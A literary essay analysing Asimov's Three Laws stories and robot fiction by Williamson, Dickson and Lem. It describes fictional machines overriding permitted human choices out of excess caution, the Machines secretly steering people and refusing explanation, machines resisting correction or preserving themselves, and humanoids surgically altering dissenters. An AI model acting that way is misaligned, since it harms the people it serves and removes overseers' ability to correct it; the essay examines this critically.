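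Better wording would not have prevented the failures in the other two stories. Herbie reads the feelings behind the words, and more careful phrasing would not have changed those feelings. In "Reason", Donovan roars urgently at the robots, but to no effect, because they no longer believe they have to obey him.

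## What counts as harm and who counts as human in Asimov's later stories

In "Runaround" everybody agrees on what the Laws mean, and the men are in danger because two of the Laws push a robot in opposite directions. "Liar!" had already stretched "harm" to cover hurt feelings. In stories Asimov published between 1946 and 1957, it is also unclear whose harm matters, how much a robot has to know, and who is a human being. The earliest of these, "Evidence", appeared in *Astounding* in September 1946, six months before "Little Lost Robot".

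### Why a robot should obey

"Evidence" is about an election campaign. Francis Quinn, a politician who works behind the scenes, wants to stop the district attorney, Stephen Byerley, from becoming mayor. Quinn's investigators have never seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, and Quinn tells U.S. Robots that Byerley is a robot. The law forbids robots on inhabited worlds, and the company is the only maker of positronic robots, so it can't ignore the charge. Susan Calvin visits Byerley with an apple in her purse. He eats it, but she says this proves nothing, because anyone who could build such a good copy of a man would have made it able to eat.

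Calvin tells Quinn that he could prove his case by dissecting Byerley or taking an X-ray. He could also watch how Byerley behaves, but this could only prove that Byerley is not a robot, if he breaks one of the Laws. If Byerley keeps all three, he may be a robot "and may simply be a very good man", because the Laws, Calvin says, are also "the essential guiding principles of a good many of the world's ethical systems". People have an instinct of self-preservation, which corresponds to the Third Law. Good people defer to proper authority, such as a doctor, a boss or the government, even when it reduces their comfort or safety, which corresponds to the Second. They also love others as themselves and risk their lives to save them, which corresponds to the First.

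The comparison is weakest for the Second Law. A robot may disobey a human only to prevent harm, whereas a decent person has other reasons for refusing an order. A clerk may refuse to put a false date on a letter even if it would harm nobody, and a son may refuse to break a promise to his dead father. A few minutes later, when Lanning complains that she has been too frank with Quinn, Calvin herself offers him the truth or her resignation and says, "I won't lie for you." She objects to the lie because it is a lie, even though it would help her employer. A robot given the same order would have to lie unless doing so hurt somebody.

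Most of the authorities on Calvin's list also have limits. A doctor's authority covers health, and a boss's covers work. The Second Law gives every human being authority over a robot in everything. Because the Third Law ranks below any order, a robot must even destroy itself if a stranger tells it to, and few people would say that a good man must do the same.

These differences do not undermine Calvin's argument about Byerley, which requires only that a very good man might never break the Laws where Quinn could see him. Her argument explains why Quinn cannot tell a robot from such a man, but not why a robot owes anybody obedience. Asimov later justified the Laws differently, by saying that they apply to every tool. A tool must be safe to use, must do its job unless that would harm the user, and must stay intact unless its use or somebody's safety requires otherwise. This easily explains obedience,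 since people expect a tool to do what its user wants. But it is hard to reconcile with Calvin's view, because if a robot is enough like a very good man to pass for one, comparing it to a tool no longer settles what it owes the person giving the orders.

### Whose harm counts

Lanning thinks he can quickly show that Byerley is not a robot. As a district attorney, Byerley sends people to prison and to their deaths. Lanning says no robot could do this, because the Laws forbid harming any human being, guilty or not, "variety skunk, or variety angel."

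Calvin answers with the example of a madman about to set fire to a house with people inside. A robot would have to stop him, and if killing him were the only way, it would try its best not to but might still do it. The robot would then need psychotherapy, because it would have broken the First Law to keep that law "in a higher sense". Byerley's case is milder, she says, since he has killed nobody. He brings out the facts, a jury decides on guilt, a judge passes sentence and an executioner carries it out. She has also found from his record that he has never demanded the death penalty and has spoken for abolishing it.

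Calvin defends Byerley with two arguments. The first is that other people do the killing. This would not satisfy the inaction clause, because a prosecutor knows where his evidence may lead and could prevent the killing by staying silent. Her defence therefore depends on the second argument, that he protects "the greater number". But the printed First Law refers only to "a human being", without mentioning numbers, and the madman is a human being too. Calvin's robot has to weigh one person against several, and once that is allowed, somebody has to set limits on it.

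"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) extends the idea of harm to the whole human race. In 2052 Byerley is World Co-ordinator, and four enormous positronic computers, called the Machines, plan the economies of Earth's four regions. They have ended unemployment and famine, and people follow their advice because it is good. Humans can no longer check the Machines' circuits, because mathematicians designed a brain to help with the calculations for a better one, used that one to design the next, and repeated the step ten times.

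Byerley has noticed small errors. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén have fallen behind, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. When he asks the Machine to explain the steel figure, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." He suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and other powerful men who resent taking instructions from a computer. He believes its members are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the society.

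Calvin tells him it won't work because nobody can disobey the Machines in any way that matters. Each time an executive departs from the advice, his departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. As an invented example, suppose a Machine wants a steelmaker to produce 100,000 tons and has learned that he always exceeds its figure by a tenth. It tells him to make about 91,000, and he defies it as usual by producing 100,000. This works only if his habits are regular. If he decided by tossing a coin, the Machine could correct only his average output. Calvin does not consider this possibility and is confident that "the Machine knows".

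Calvin believes that the Machines make their errors deliberately. They serve humanity as a whole, so their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity most and that losing the Machines would cause the most disruption, so they protect themselves first, for humanity's sake, by easing their opponents out of positions of power. A plant owner named Vrasayana loses his factory to a competitor that the Machine failed to warn him about, and becomes an engineer in the new plant. Villafranca, the engineer of the Mexican canal, loses his post after a cave-in. Calvin says that a Machine may harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number.

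This nearly reverses the ranking of the Laws. Self-preservation comes last for an ordinary robot but close to the top for a Machine, because the Machine's survival is now a means of keeping the First Law. Obedience hardly matters. People still ask the questions and can ignore the answers, but the Machines allow for that and steer them anyway. Byerley cannot order the Machines to stop, because they would treat the order as another danger to humanity. They cannot tell him what they are doing, because the knowledge would hurt human pride. Herbie in "Liar!" keeps silent for the same reason, though only a few people's feelings are at stake.

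The harm may not be as minimal as Calvin claims. Villafranca insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. If Calvin is right about the Machines, he was probably telling the truth, and the Machine let a canal wall collapse to remove one engineer. The official who tells Byerley about it thinks nobody died but is not sure. A human manager who arranged a cave-in to get rid of a colleague could hardly call the harm minimal just because the workers happened to survive.

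Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess based on a lifetime with robots, and the evidence in the story is thin. Byerley started from failures and found society members behind several of them. But the society recruits people who run factories and large projects, so he would expect some of its members to be in charge of failed projects anyway. To link the society to the failures, he would need to know how often projects fail under other managers.

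Byerley's own officials give him more ordinary explanations. Ching, who governs the Eastern Region, says that waste over the past year was less than a tenth of one per cent of production. Byerley objects that it was once nearer a thousandth, and Ching replies that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold in ten years and that imperfections increase with complexity. Mackenzie, in the north, points out that the Machines know only what people can put into figures. Cotton buyers judge a bale by feeling, teasing and even licking a tuft, and since they can't explain how they do it, nobody can give a Machine the data. Either explanation would account for small errors without a plan behind them, but not for the Machine's strange reply about the steel, which is Calvin's best evidence.

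Byerley finds her conclusion horrible. Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, because humanity's future was always at the mercy of the climate, economic forces and war. She does not claim to know where the Machines are taking humanity. It might be to a farming society, complete urbanisation, a caste system or anarchy, but she trusts them to have worked out which is best.

### From the Machines to the Zeroth Law

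Asimov returned to the idea in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robot Daneel Olivaw names it the Zeroth Law because lower-numbered Laws take precedence. It forbids a robot to injure humanity as a whole, or to let humanity be harmed by failing to act. Apart from the word "robot", Asimov's wording of it is practically the same as Calvin's sentence of 1950. The other three Laws now apply only when they do not conflict with the Zeroth Law.

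In the meantime, a French translator came close to stating the rule. In *The Caves of Steel*, the detective Elijah Baley thinks bitterly that a robot cannot harm a human being unless it is clever enough to see that the harm is for humankind's long-term good. Jacques Brécard's 1956 translation turned this into an explicit exception to the First Law for a robot that can prove the harm would ultimately benefit humanity. Some readers think this anticipated the Zeroth Law, but Calvin had already stated the principle in print six years earlier.

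The outlook in the novels of the 1980s is less hopeful than Calvin's. The robots arrive at the new law by reasoning, without anyone building it into them. Giskard, a robot who can read minds, is the first to act on it. He cannot be certain that his action will benefit humanity, and the doubt destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the law was an answer in theory, but that in practice the robots could never decide what it required. He explains that a human being is a concrete object whose injuries a robot can estimate, while "humanity is an abstraction."

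Daneel's objection applies equally to the Machines. Calvin avoids it by assuming that harm to humanity means economic disruption, which a computer can measure. But she also allows that a society with less culture and fewer people might be happier, and getting there would surely disrupt the economy a great deal. She therefore ends up trusting the Machines to judge harm by something other than economic disruption, the measure that made their task manageable.

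### What a robot knows

A robot can also do harm without breaking the ordinary First Law if it doesn't know that its actions will hurt someone. Asimov uses this in *The Naked Sun*, a murder mystery set on the planet Solaria. Milicia (2019), in *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun*, dates its serial version in *Astounding* to October to December 1956 and the book to 1957. Baley, who comes from Earth, investigates with his partner, Daneel. According to Fandom's *The Naked Sun*, an entry in a fan-edited encyclopedia, the Solarian Leebig uses two robots to poison the local investigator. The Laws only prevent a robot from knowingly killing a person or knowingly letting one come to harm.

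The word "knowingly" leaves a gap. Suppose a man tells one robot to empty a packet of poisonous powder into a jug to clean it, then tells a second robot to fill a guest's glass from the jug. The first robot doesn't know that anyone will drink from the jug, and the second doesn't know what is in it. Harm can be predicted only by combining what the two robots know, so each checks its own order against the First Law and finds nothing wrong. The man knows both facts, but the Laws don't apply to him.

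Using more robots makes the crime easier to hide, because each one can have a smaller and more innocent part. The man doesn't have to alter a robot's brain, as the makers of Nestor 10 did in "Little Lost Robot", or give an unusually forceful order. The inaction clause doesn't prevent the crime, because it requires a robot to act only on dangers it already knows about.

Leaving "knowingly" out of the Law would not help much, because no robot can foresee everything that follows from its actions, and a Law against all harm, foreseen or not, would be impossible to keep. The makers could instead require robots to ask what an order is for and to share what they know with each other. This would catch the man with the jug if the two robots happened to meet. However, robots would also question their owners before handing over a bread knife, and a determined owner could lie. The First Law does not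 specify how much a robot should find out before it obeys.

According to Fandom, Baley concludes that the method could be extended until robots fought wars, which the Three Laws were supposed to make unthinkable. A robot gunner, for instance, could fire on a ship if it believed nobody was on board. Modern readers may find this the most plausible failure in all the robot stories, because it requires only that the person giving the orders know more than the robot.

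### Who is human

The gunner would be mistaken about whether there were people on the ship. A robot might also see someone clearly but misjudge whether they are human. The Laws protect human beings and give them the right to command, but do not define "human being", so a robot has to decide whether someone is human before any Law applies.

The campaign in "Evidence" shows how hard it can be to tell a robot from a human. Lanning says that a laboratory could grow human skin and flesh over a plastic skeleton in about two months, and no outward examination would reveal the difference. Quinn sends an official with a warrant to search Byerley's house and X-ray its owner. The warrant covers "the dwelling place belonging to" Byerley. He points out that a robot cannot own property, so the wording implies that he is a human being with a right to privacy. Quinn would have to prove that Byerley is a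 robot before he could carry out a search that might prove it. The official secretly takes an X-ray, but Byerley is wearing a shield.

Calvin's other test comes when Byerley makes a speech from a balcony to a hostile crowd, and a man pushes to the front and dares him to strike. Byerley has the guards bring the man up, says that he has no reason to hit him, and then knocks him down. Calvin tells a reporter, "He's human," and Byerley wins the election. A week before he takes office, she visits him and mentions an exception that would let a robot hit someone who looks human but is only another robot.

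Byerley shares his house with a disabled man whom he calls his old teacher. Quinn believed that this man was the real Stephen Byerley, who had been crippled in a car accident and had built a robot to live the life he had lost. The teacher spent the months before the election in the country and returned shortly before the speech. Calvin suggests that he used the time to build the heckler, which Byerley neither confirms nor denies. When Byerley dies years later, he has his body atomised, and Calvin can say only that she thinks he was a robot.

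If she is right, her test failed because the blow proves that Byerley is human only if the man he hit is human, and nobody had thought to check. A robot would have the same difficulty telling what either of them was. It might obey Byerley because it took him for a man, or injure a real man without breaking the First Law because it took him for a machine. An owner who wanted a robot to hurt somebody could therefore persuade it that the victim wasn't human, and the Second Law would then require it to obey his order to attack.

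People in these stories also misjudge who is human. In *The Naked Sun*, according to Fandom, the robot Daneel comes to arrest Leebig. Leebig, who has the Solarian terror of being near other people, takes Daneel for a human and kills himself before Daneel can reach him.

### An order to keep silent

"Galley Slave", which *Galaxy* published in December 1957, is a courtroom drama and was Asimov's favourite among his Susan Calvin stories. Northeastern University leases a robot called EZ-27, or Easy, from U.S. Robots to work as a proofreader. In 2034 Simon Ninheimer, a sociology professor, sues the company. He claims that Easy deliberately altered the galley proofs, or trial printings, of his book on the social tensions of space flight. The changes misrepresent his colleagues' work and make him look incompetent. Easy refuses to answer questions about the changes.

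According to Fandom's *Galley Slave*, Calvin is certain that the robot, Easy, could not have acted without a human order, and she infers from its silence that Ninheimer has forbidden it to speak. Her inference is sound. The Second Law would require a robot with no instructions on the matter to answer, so something must outweigh the questions put to Easy. An earlier and more forceful order would do so, as with Nestor 10, and Ninheimer, whose proofs Easy was reading, had the best opportunity to give one. But this reasoning does not show who made the changes to the proofs. Easy might have made them on Ninheimer's instructions, or might have had nothing to do with them.

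The company cannot call the robot, Easy, as a witness because the courts do not admit a robot's testimony. The rule is sensible in a world of Three Laws robots, since a witness that must obey orders may say whatever its last owner told it to. In this case, however, the rule protects Ninheimer, who gave the order. The defence therefore calls him as a witness, with Easy in the courtroom.

The robot's presence matters because an order to keep silent rests only on the Second Law, which the First Law can override. If silence were harming a human being, Easy would have to speak. The company stands to lose a great deal, but the First Law does not cover companies, and the harm to its employees is indirect. Ninheimer says that he is the injured party, and if a ruined reputation counts as harm, Easy ought to help him. But telling the truth would ruin him far more. A robot that takes harm in the broad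 sense of "Liar!" has a reason to speak and also a reason to protect the man who is using it.

According to TV Tropes, a site where fans catalogue plot devices, Ninheimer made the changes himself and ordered the robot to say nothing. He explains to Calvin at the end that he expected robots like Easy to make scholars obsolete and wanted to discredit the robots. His plan is clever because it relies on the safety of the robot he calls dangerous. Easy was an ideal scapegoat because it obeyed his order, whereas a human assistant could have defended himself by telling the truth.

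### Gunn and the twenty-nine variations

| Question | Story | Does the story settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why should a robot obey? | "Evidence" | No. Calvin explains only why a robot and a good man can behave alike. |
| Whose harm counts? | "The Evitable Conflict" | Calvin answers "humanity's", but nobody can check what the Machines are doing. |
| What does the robot know? | *The Naked Sun* | Yes. A robot can take part in a crime that it does not recognise. |
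| Who is human? | "Evidence" | No. Byerley destroys the proof. |
| What if the order is to keep silent? | "Galley Slave" | Only in this case, where the culprit explains what he did. |

In 1982 the science fiction scholar James Gunn proposed reading all the robot stories through "the ambiguity in the Three Laws" and said that Asimov had "played twenty-nine variations upon a theme". This reading fits "Evidence" and "The Evitable Conflict" very well, since Asimov bases the first plot on the words "human being" and the second on replacing them with "humanity".

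Ambiguity in the Laws explains *The Naked Sun* less well. Poisoning is clearly harm, and the two robots involved would have refused if they had known what they were doing. They lack information that a more precise Law would not give them. In "Galley Slave" the order to keep silent is clear, and Ninheimer's fraud depends as much on the rules of evidence as on the Laws of Robotics. "Runaround" also fits poorly, because Speedy understands both of the Laws that trap him and the problem is their strength.

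A few of Asimov's stories do not fit the scheme. In "Sally", cars with positronic brains can injure and kill people despite the First Law. In "First Law" (1956), which many readers regard as a tall tale, a robot disobeys that law.

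## Machines that protect too much or obey too exactly in stories by other writers

Asimov's robots usually go wrong because two Laws conflict or because a robot lacks some fact about the people around it. Other writers of the period described machines that work exactly as their makers intended and still do harm. Jack Williamson's humanoids protect people so thoroughly that they accept hardly any orders. In stories by Gordon R. Dickson and Stanisław Lem, machines follow their instructions exactly, and nobody has given them a reason to stop.

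### How the humanoids take over

Williamson had been selling science fiction since 1928 when his novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, four months after "Little Lost Robot". Williamson's main character, Underhill, sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. The androids are huge, clumsy and literal. When the family is late for dinner, Underhill's own android starts clearing away the untouched plates, and he has to repeat "stop" slowly, at the right pitch and rhythm, before it halts.

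One afternoon Underhill finds a new building on his usual walk home. It belongs to the Humanoid Institute, and the sign in the window gives its machines' motto, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." This is their only rule, the Prime Directive. A small black machine greets him by name and tells him that the Institute employs no human salesmen, because it exists to serve people and doesn't need them to serve it. The machine offers his wife a free trial and says the Institute will call on him the next day, since it is time to discuss closing his business.

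The humanoids take over Two Rivers without violence and, as far as Underhill can tell, without breaking any law. In the morning one of them asks him to sign his property over to the Institute in exchange for its service. He says he prefers to run his own business and support his own family, and it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive because people no longer need to care for themselves. He shouts at it to get out. Humanoids obey orders that put nobody at risk, so it lays the form on his desk, tells him he may consult a lawyer, and leaves.

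Underhill's refusal to sign makes little difference. One of his salesmen phones to resign because he now has a humanoid, which has told him he doesn't have to work. A woman who bought an android the week before wants her money back. The bank has seen the size of the Institute's deposit and won't lend Underhill any more money. Two humanoids deliver his next consignment of androids because the trucking company has already signed. Everybody else in town has made a free and fairly sensible choice, and together these choices have ruined him. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, an essay on Williamson and Asimov, describes the final step, when a bank now run by the humanoids seizes the firm's assets.

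Underhill runs a stop light while driving home in a fury, and a humanoid police officer catches up with him. It asks only that he drive safely for the time being, and has no interest in punishing him. It explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel, and that police will be unnecessary once machines supervise everybody completely. It tells him not to be afraid, because humanoids cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another."

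One brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls all the humanoids. Whatever one of them learns, the rest know, so a humanoid that Underhill has never met can address him by name. Williamson invented a force called rhodomagnetism to explain this. Its effects travel at infinite speed and weaken in proportion to distance, while gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the brain can open Underhill's kitchen door from 109 light-years away. Underhill first hears of the force from Sledge, a sick old man whom his wife, Aurora, has taken in as a lodger. Underhill keeps score of the impossible things Aurora's lodgers say, and he counts Sledge's claims among them. The next morning, a humanoid mentions that it is rhodomagnetic.

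### What they forbid, and what happens to the unhappy

Stoddard lists some of the prohibitions. Aurora may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She may not drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents. She may not even read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

Sledge turns out to have invented the humanoids. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, a plot summary, they made people on Wing IV miserable, and by then he could no longer stop them, so he left to keep them from taking over everywhere else. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years. He and Underhill build a device to strike at Wing IV from the garage apartment. Writing Atlas describes it as a way to turn off the Prime Directive, while Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson*, a review of the sequel, describes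 an attempt to destroy the central brain. Either would have freed Two Rivers, since every unit depends on that brain, but the device fails.

Sledge has a weak heart and now needs urgent treatment, which he can get only by accepting the humanoids' help. When Underhill visits him in hospital, Sledge is healthier. The humanoids say a brain tumour made him believe he had created them and try to rebel. A humanoid drives Underhill home, and he gives in and accepts its service, though he privately thinks of his life as a prison.

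The tumour diagnosis makes an operation on a rebel look like medical care. Stoddard describes the practice without that excuse, saying that people who chafe at the protection undergo brain surgery and afterwards neither want to rebel nor remember that they ever did. This follows from the Prime Directive if unhappiness is a kind of harm. If a woman is miserable because she may not cook, the humanoids have to relieve her misery. Letting her cook would expose her to knives and the stove again, so they remove the misery by surgery. They can then both obey and guard her, because she no longer gives orders that they would have to refuse.

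The humanoids' one exception to the ban on injury does not seem to allow such an operation, because it covers injury that protects "another", and a frustrated cook threatens nobody except perhaps herself. The humanoids could argue that Sledge's device endangered everyone in their care, but to operate on the cook they must believe that cutting into her brain does not injure her, and nobody can correct them.

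### The bomb and the crib

Williamson later gave two explanations of the story's origin. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), drawn from conversations in the mid-1980s, he recalled writing it immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had just cast its shadow over science fiction. He worried that well-intentioned inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. The plot grew from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion was untroubled by gravity, radiation or extreme temperatures. Rereading the fragment made him feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways. In his notes, he described the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive."

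Williamson's other explanation goes back to a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, where he spent his first three years. The house had curtains for doors and scorpions on its mud floor, and his mother feared them as well as kidnappers, bears and mountain lions. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it long after he needed to crawl. Williamson understood that she meant well, and said this was the trap, because he could not hate the people who were frustrating him. He believed the experience had left him with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection."

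Williamson's account of the bomb is easier to trust, because the date fits and he refers to working notes. He connected the story with the crib only much later, after two spells of psychoanalysis and while still calling himself a Freudian, so he was likely to look for causes in his early childhood. But the crib resembles the plot far more closely. An atomic bomb is built to harm an enemy, whereas the humanoids are as solicitous as any mother, and Underhill finds it pointless even to hit one. In the line printed under the title, Astounding Science Fiction also presented protection as the danger, and service and obedience as good.

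### How safe is safe enough?

Williamson does not specify how dangerous an activity has to be before a humanoid forbids it. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Let p be the chance that carrying out an order will injure somebody, and let t be the highest chance that the machine accepts. The machine overrides an order whenever

p > t

| Order | p | t = 1 in 100 | t = 1 in 100,000 | t = 0 |
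|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me run the red light" | 1 in 50 | Overrides | Overrides | Overrides |
| "Let me drive to work" | 1 in 10,000 | Obeys | Overrides | Overrides |
| "Let me cook dinner" | 1 in 20,000 | Obeys | Overrides | Overrides |
| "Let me read in bed" | 1 in 10 million | Obeys | Obeys | Overrides |

Most people would be glad to have the machine in the car if t were 1 in 100, but with t at 0 the same rule would make it override every order, because nothing anyone does is perfectly safe. A person reading in bed, for example, may fall asleep with the lamp on.

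A good deal also depends on what counts as one order. Suppose Underhill gives a standing order to let him drive himself to work every day. The chance of at least one injury in n drives is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is just under 1 in 100 for 100 drives and just over it for 101. A machine with t at 1 in 100 would allow every single drive, yet it would refuse the standing order if it added the risks up over four months. Over 20,000 drives, roughly a working lifetime of going there and back, the chance is about 86 per cent. A machine that looked far enough ahead would forbid driving without being at all fussy about a single trip.

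The humanoids seem to compare risks. They take the wheel from Underhill because they drive better than he does, and he still gets home. They cannot be refusing all risk, since a humanoid driver must have some chance of crashing too, and Underhill might slip if he walked home. A machine that accepted no risk could neither drive him nor leave him where he was.

Write p₁ for the risk when Underhill does something himself and p₂ for the risk when a humanoid does it for him. A machine that always prefers the safer way overrides him whenever

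p₁ > p₂

If his risk is 1 in 10,000 and the humanoid's is 1 in 10 million, the humanoid drives. It would still drive if he were the best driver in the country, with a risk of 1 in a million. At the roadside, one of the humanoids tells him that they are naturally superior, with better senses, better materials and a brain that never sleeps. If that holds for every task, they would take over everything he does by the same reasoning. Yet choosing the safer of two ways to do something is an ordinary principle, and most hospitals would say they follow it.

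To let him drive, the machine has to give some weight, b, to his doing it himself, and override him only when

p₁ − p₂ > b

If b were 1 in 1,000, the humanoids would let Underhill keep his car but stop him from running a red light. They act as though b were zero. Of their instructions to "serve", "obey" and "guard", only "obey" gives them a reason to set b higher, and "guard" overrides it whenever the two conflict.

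### The same words as Asimov's

Stoddard finds it striking that Asimov's robots and Williamson's humanoids follow the same basic rules yet behave so differently. Both must obey people and keep them from harm. The humanoids' Prime Directive does not mention self-protection, but Stoddard points out that they preserve themselves anyway, because a wrecked machine can't serve, obey or guard anyone. The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" protect themselves for much the same reason.

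The Three Laws openly rank preventing harm above obedience, whereas the Prime Directive mentions obedience first and leaves its buyers to discover the ranking. That openness makes it odder that a Three Laws robot does not behave like a humanoid. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* gives the example of an elderly person who wants to take a steep walk. She may rationally prefer living with the effects of a fall to living under constant monitoring, but a robot that respected her decision would break the First Law through inaction. The article argues that both robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's choice if it risks only minor injury.

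Asimov had already described a similar problem in "Little Lost Robot", where robots kept interfering when physicists worked in gamma fields. The physicists had the same complaint as Underhill has about driving, but they could take it to the manufacturer. The inventor of Underhill's robots lives over his garage but can do nothing about them.

Elsewhere, Asimov's robots are less intrusive, mainly because they notice less. Most of them act only on immediate dangers, though the wording of the First Law does not limit them to these. Herbie, the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", is quite close to the humanoids because it also treats unhappiness as an injury. But Herbie is alone in a laboratory and can prevent unhappiness only by lying, whereas the humanoids have surgeons.

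By the end of their second day in Two Rivers, the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" control the trucks, the police and probably the bank. A Three Laws robot, by contrast, belongs to a company or a customer and can be sent back if it becomes a nuisance. A single household machine with the same Prime Directive would be comic, like a fussy butler. Much of what is frightening in the story comes from the humanoids' control of the whole town.

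Stoddard attributes the contrast between the two writers to politics. In the 1930s and 1940s, liberals tended to regard government agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives thought the agencies were using public welfare as a pretext for taking away choice. He reads Asimov's Machines as a planned economy that works and the humanoids as one that smothers everyone. The deed of assignment and the single enterprise that replaces all the others fit this reading well. Williamson's recollections support it only partly. He talked about the bomb and the crib, and he agreed with McCaffery's suggestion that the humanoids could represent any protection that becomes constricting, from a seat belt to a government. He called himself an individualist, but he also thought total freedom can be as destructive as total control.

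### *The Humanoids*: can the rule be changed?

Williamson continued the story in *And Searching Mind*, a serial that ran in *Astounding* from March to May 1948, according to *Dimension X*, a Tangent Online article on the 1950 radio version of "With Folded Hands". The serial became a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. It begins ninety years later on another planet, where a physicist named Forester runs a secret government project to build a rhodomagnetic bomb. The humanoids arrive, dismantle his project because it is too dangerous, and keep his wife happy with euphoride, a mind-wiping drug. Forester joins a band of misfits who can read thoughts, move objects by willpower and teleport. They set out for Wing IV to alter the Prime Directive.

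This is a more exact remedy than Sledge's, because it would leave people with useful machines and change only what the machines are for. But the Prime Directive is a standing order that humans cannot cancel with another order. A humanoid that guarded people less would allow them to come to more harm, so the directive requires it to refuse any order to relax the directive. That leaves force and trickery, and neither is promising against a brain that watches every world it has reached.

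The novel also gives the humanoids a much better case than they had in Two Rivers. Forester is building a weapon that a reader in 1948, worried about the atomic bomb, might well have wanted someone to dismantle. Near the end, the humanoids' inventor, now called Warren Mansfield, argues for the good they do, and Fantasy Literature finds his argument almost convincing. People under the humanoids may still paint, think, play and laze about, but they may not take part in sports.

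Readers have disagreed about what the ending means. The Kirkus review of a 1996 edition of *The Humanoids* calls the conclusion of the novelette chilling and the novel more hopeful. Stoddard allows that the book may endorse the humanoids, or may be grimly ironic in the manner of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Williamson thought the ending unsatisfactory. He told McCaffery that he had seen reviews in about fifty newspapers, and no two read it the same way. Campbell, his editor at *Astounding*, had been interested in research on telepathy and suggested that human mental powers might defeat the machines. Williamson had planned a darker ending in which the humanoids would acquire those powers and use them to brainwash everyone. The last pages would have been narrated from the point of view of people conditioned to believe they were happy.

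It is hard to see how he could have made such an ending clear. If a machine can change what people want, their contentment is no evidence that it has treated them well, and neither is a character's argument on its behalf. Readers who have seen what happened to Sledge in the hospital have good reason to distrust Mansfield's speech, however sound it is.

### Machines that only do as they are told

In Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), a man with no mechanical guardian to protect him is executed because of errors in coded records. Dickson tells the story entirely through letters and circulars. A book club sends a member an unwanted copy of Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*, and bills him again after he returns it. The account goes to a collection agency, which threatens him with court. Someone then miscodes a record card, and the debt becomes a criminal case. Because the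 card connects the man with "Kidnapped" and Robert Louis Stevenson, he is charged with kidnapping. The records also show that Stevenson is dead, so the charge rises to murder, which carries the death penalty. The authorities eventually recognise the mistakes and issue a pardon, but another coding error prevents it from arriving in time.

Every machine in the story works properly, obeys its instructions, and correctly processes the record it receives. People filled in the cards, so every mistake could be called a human one, but the system has no step at which anyone reads the whole file. A clerk who did would have laughed and thrown it away. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, a murderer splits a poisoning between two robots so that neither knows enough to refuse. The knowledge in this story is just as scattered, but nobody meant to hurt the man.

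A First Law would not have helped much at the start, because nothing about a bill for a book suggests that it will lead to an execution, but it would have helped at the end. A humanoid would have released the prisoner without waiting for the pardon, though it would probably also have taken away his books. A machine must be able to question instructions, or it can kill a man over a clerical error, but if it questions all of them it can keep him from making dinner. Building one that questions the right instructions is difficult because it has to understand what the people giving them were trying to do.

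The Polish writer Stanisław Lem treated the same failure as comedy. *The Cyberiad* (1965) is about two rival inventors, Trurl and Klapaucius, who are robots themselves. In "How the World Was Saved", Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with the letter n, and Klapaucius tells it to make nothing. The machine could comply by standing still, but it treats the order as a task and begins removing things from the universe. Zebrowski (2021) observes in *Artificial instinct* that the names of the things it removed now sound like nonsense, as if the things had left no trace. Like "go lose yourself", the order that led Nestor 10 to hide among sixty-two other robots, Klapaucius's order has both a harmless meaning and a disastrous one, and a person would know which he intended or at least ask.

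In another of Lem's tales, about a computer that fights a dragon, a hardware fault saves everybody by changing the word "electrosaur" to "electrosauce". The joke depends on the same obedience that causes the trouble, since the machine will make a sauce as unquestioningly as it will build a monster. Zebrowski argues that Lem's robot stories are mostly about human and social failures rather than broken machinery. These two stories fit her description, because in both the danger begins with what somebody asked for.

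### Could rules bind a truly intelligent machine?

Lem's work gives two reasons to doubt the assumption behind everything so far, that engineers can put a rule into a machine's mind and it will stay there. The first comes from *Summa Technologiae*, his theoretical book of the 1960s. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* explains that most researchers then hoped to program intelligence rule by rule, but Lem expected such designs to be inferior to looser ones that had evolved. He also warned that people should not expect to understand something more intelligent than themselves. If he was right, the makers of a very intelligent machine would have grown it without writing out its thoughts. They would have no obvious place to insert "a robot may not injure a human being" and no way to check whether the machine understood "injure" as they did.

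The other reason comes from Lem's stories, in which robots lie, write poetry, hold grudges and philosophise. One of Trurl's machines insists that two and two make seven, and when he contradicts it, it tears itself from its foundations and hunts him. Zebrowski thinks anyone trying to copy the human mind should expect this, because the mind's faults come from the way it works. On that view, a robot that could think like a person but never do harm would be a different sort of mind rather than a safer version of the human one, and nobody knows how to make it. Zebrowski calls Asimov's Laws "completely untenable", though she mainly wants to show that scholars quote them too much, and she sets aside their content.

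Together, these ideas amount to a serious objection. An intelligent machine can examine its own reasons for acting, and it will eventually ask why it should follow the rule. Cutie does roughly this in "Reason" when it considers the claim that men built it, finds the claim unconvincing, and stops taking their orders.

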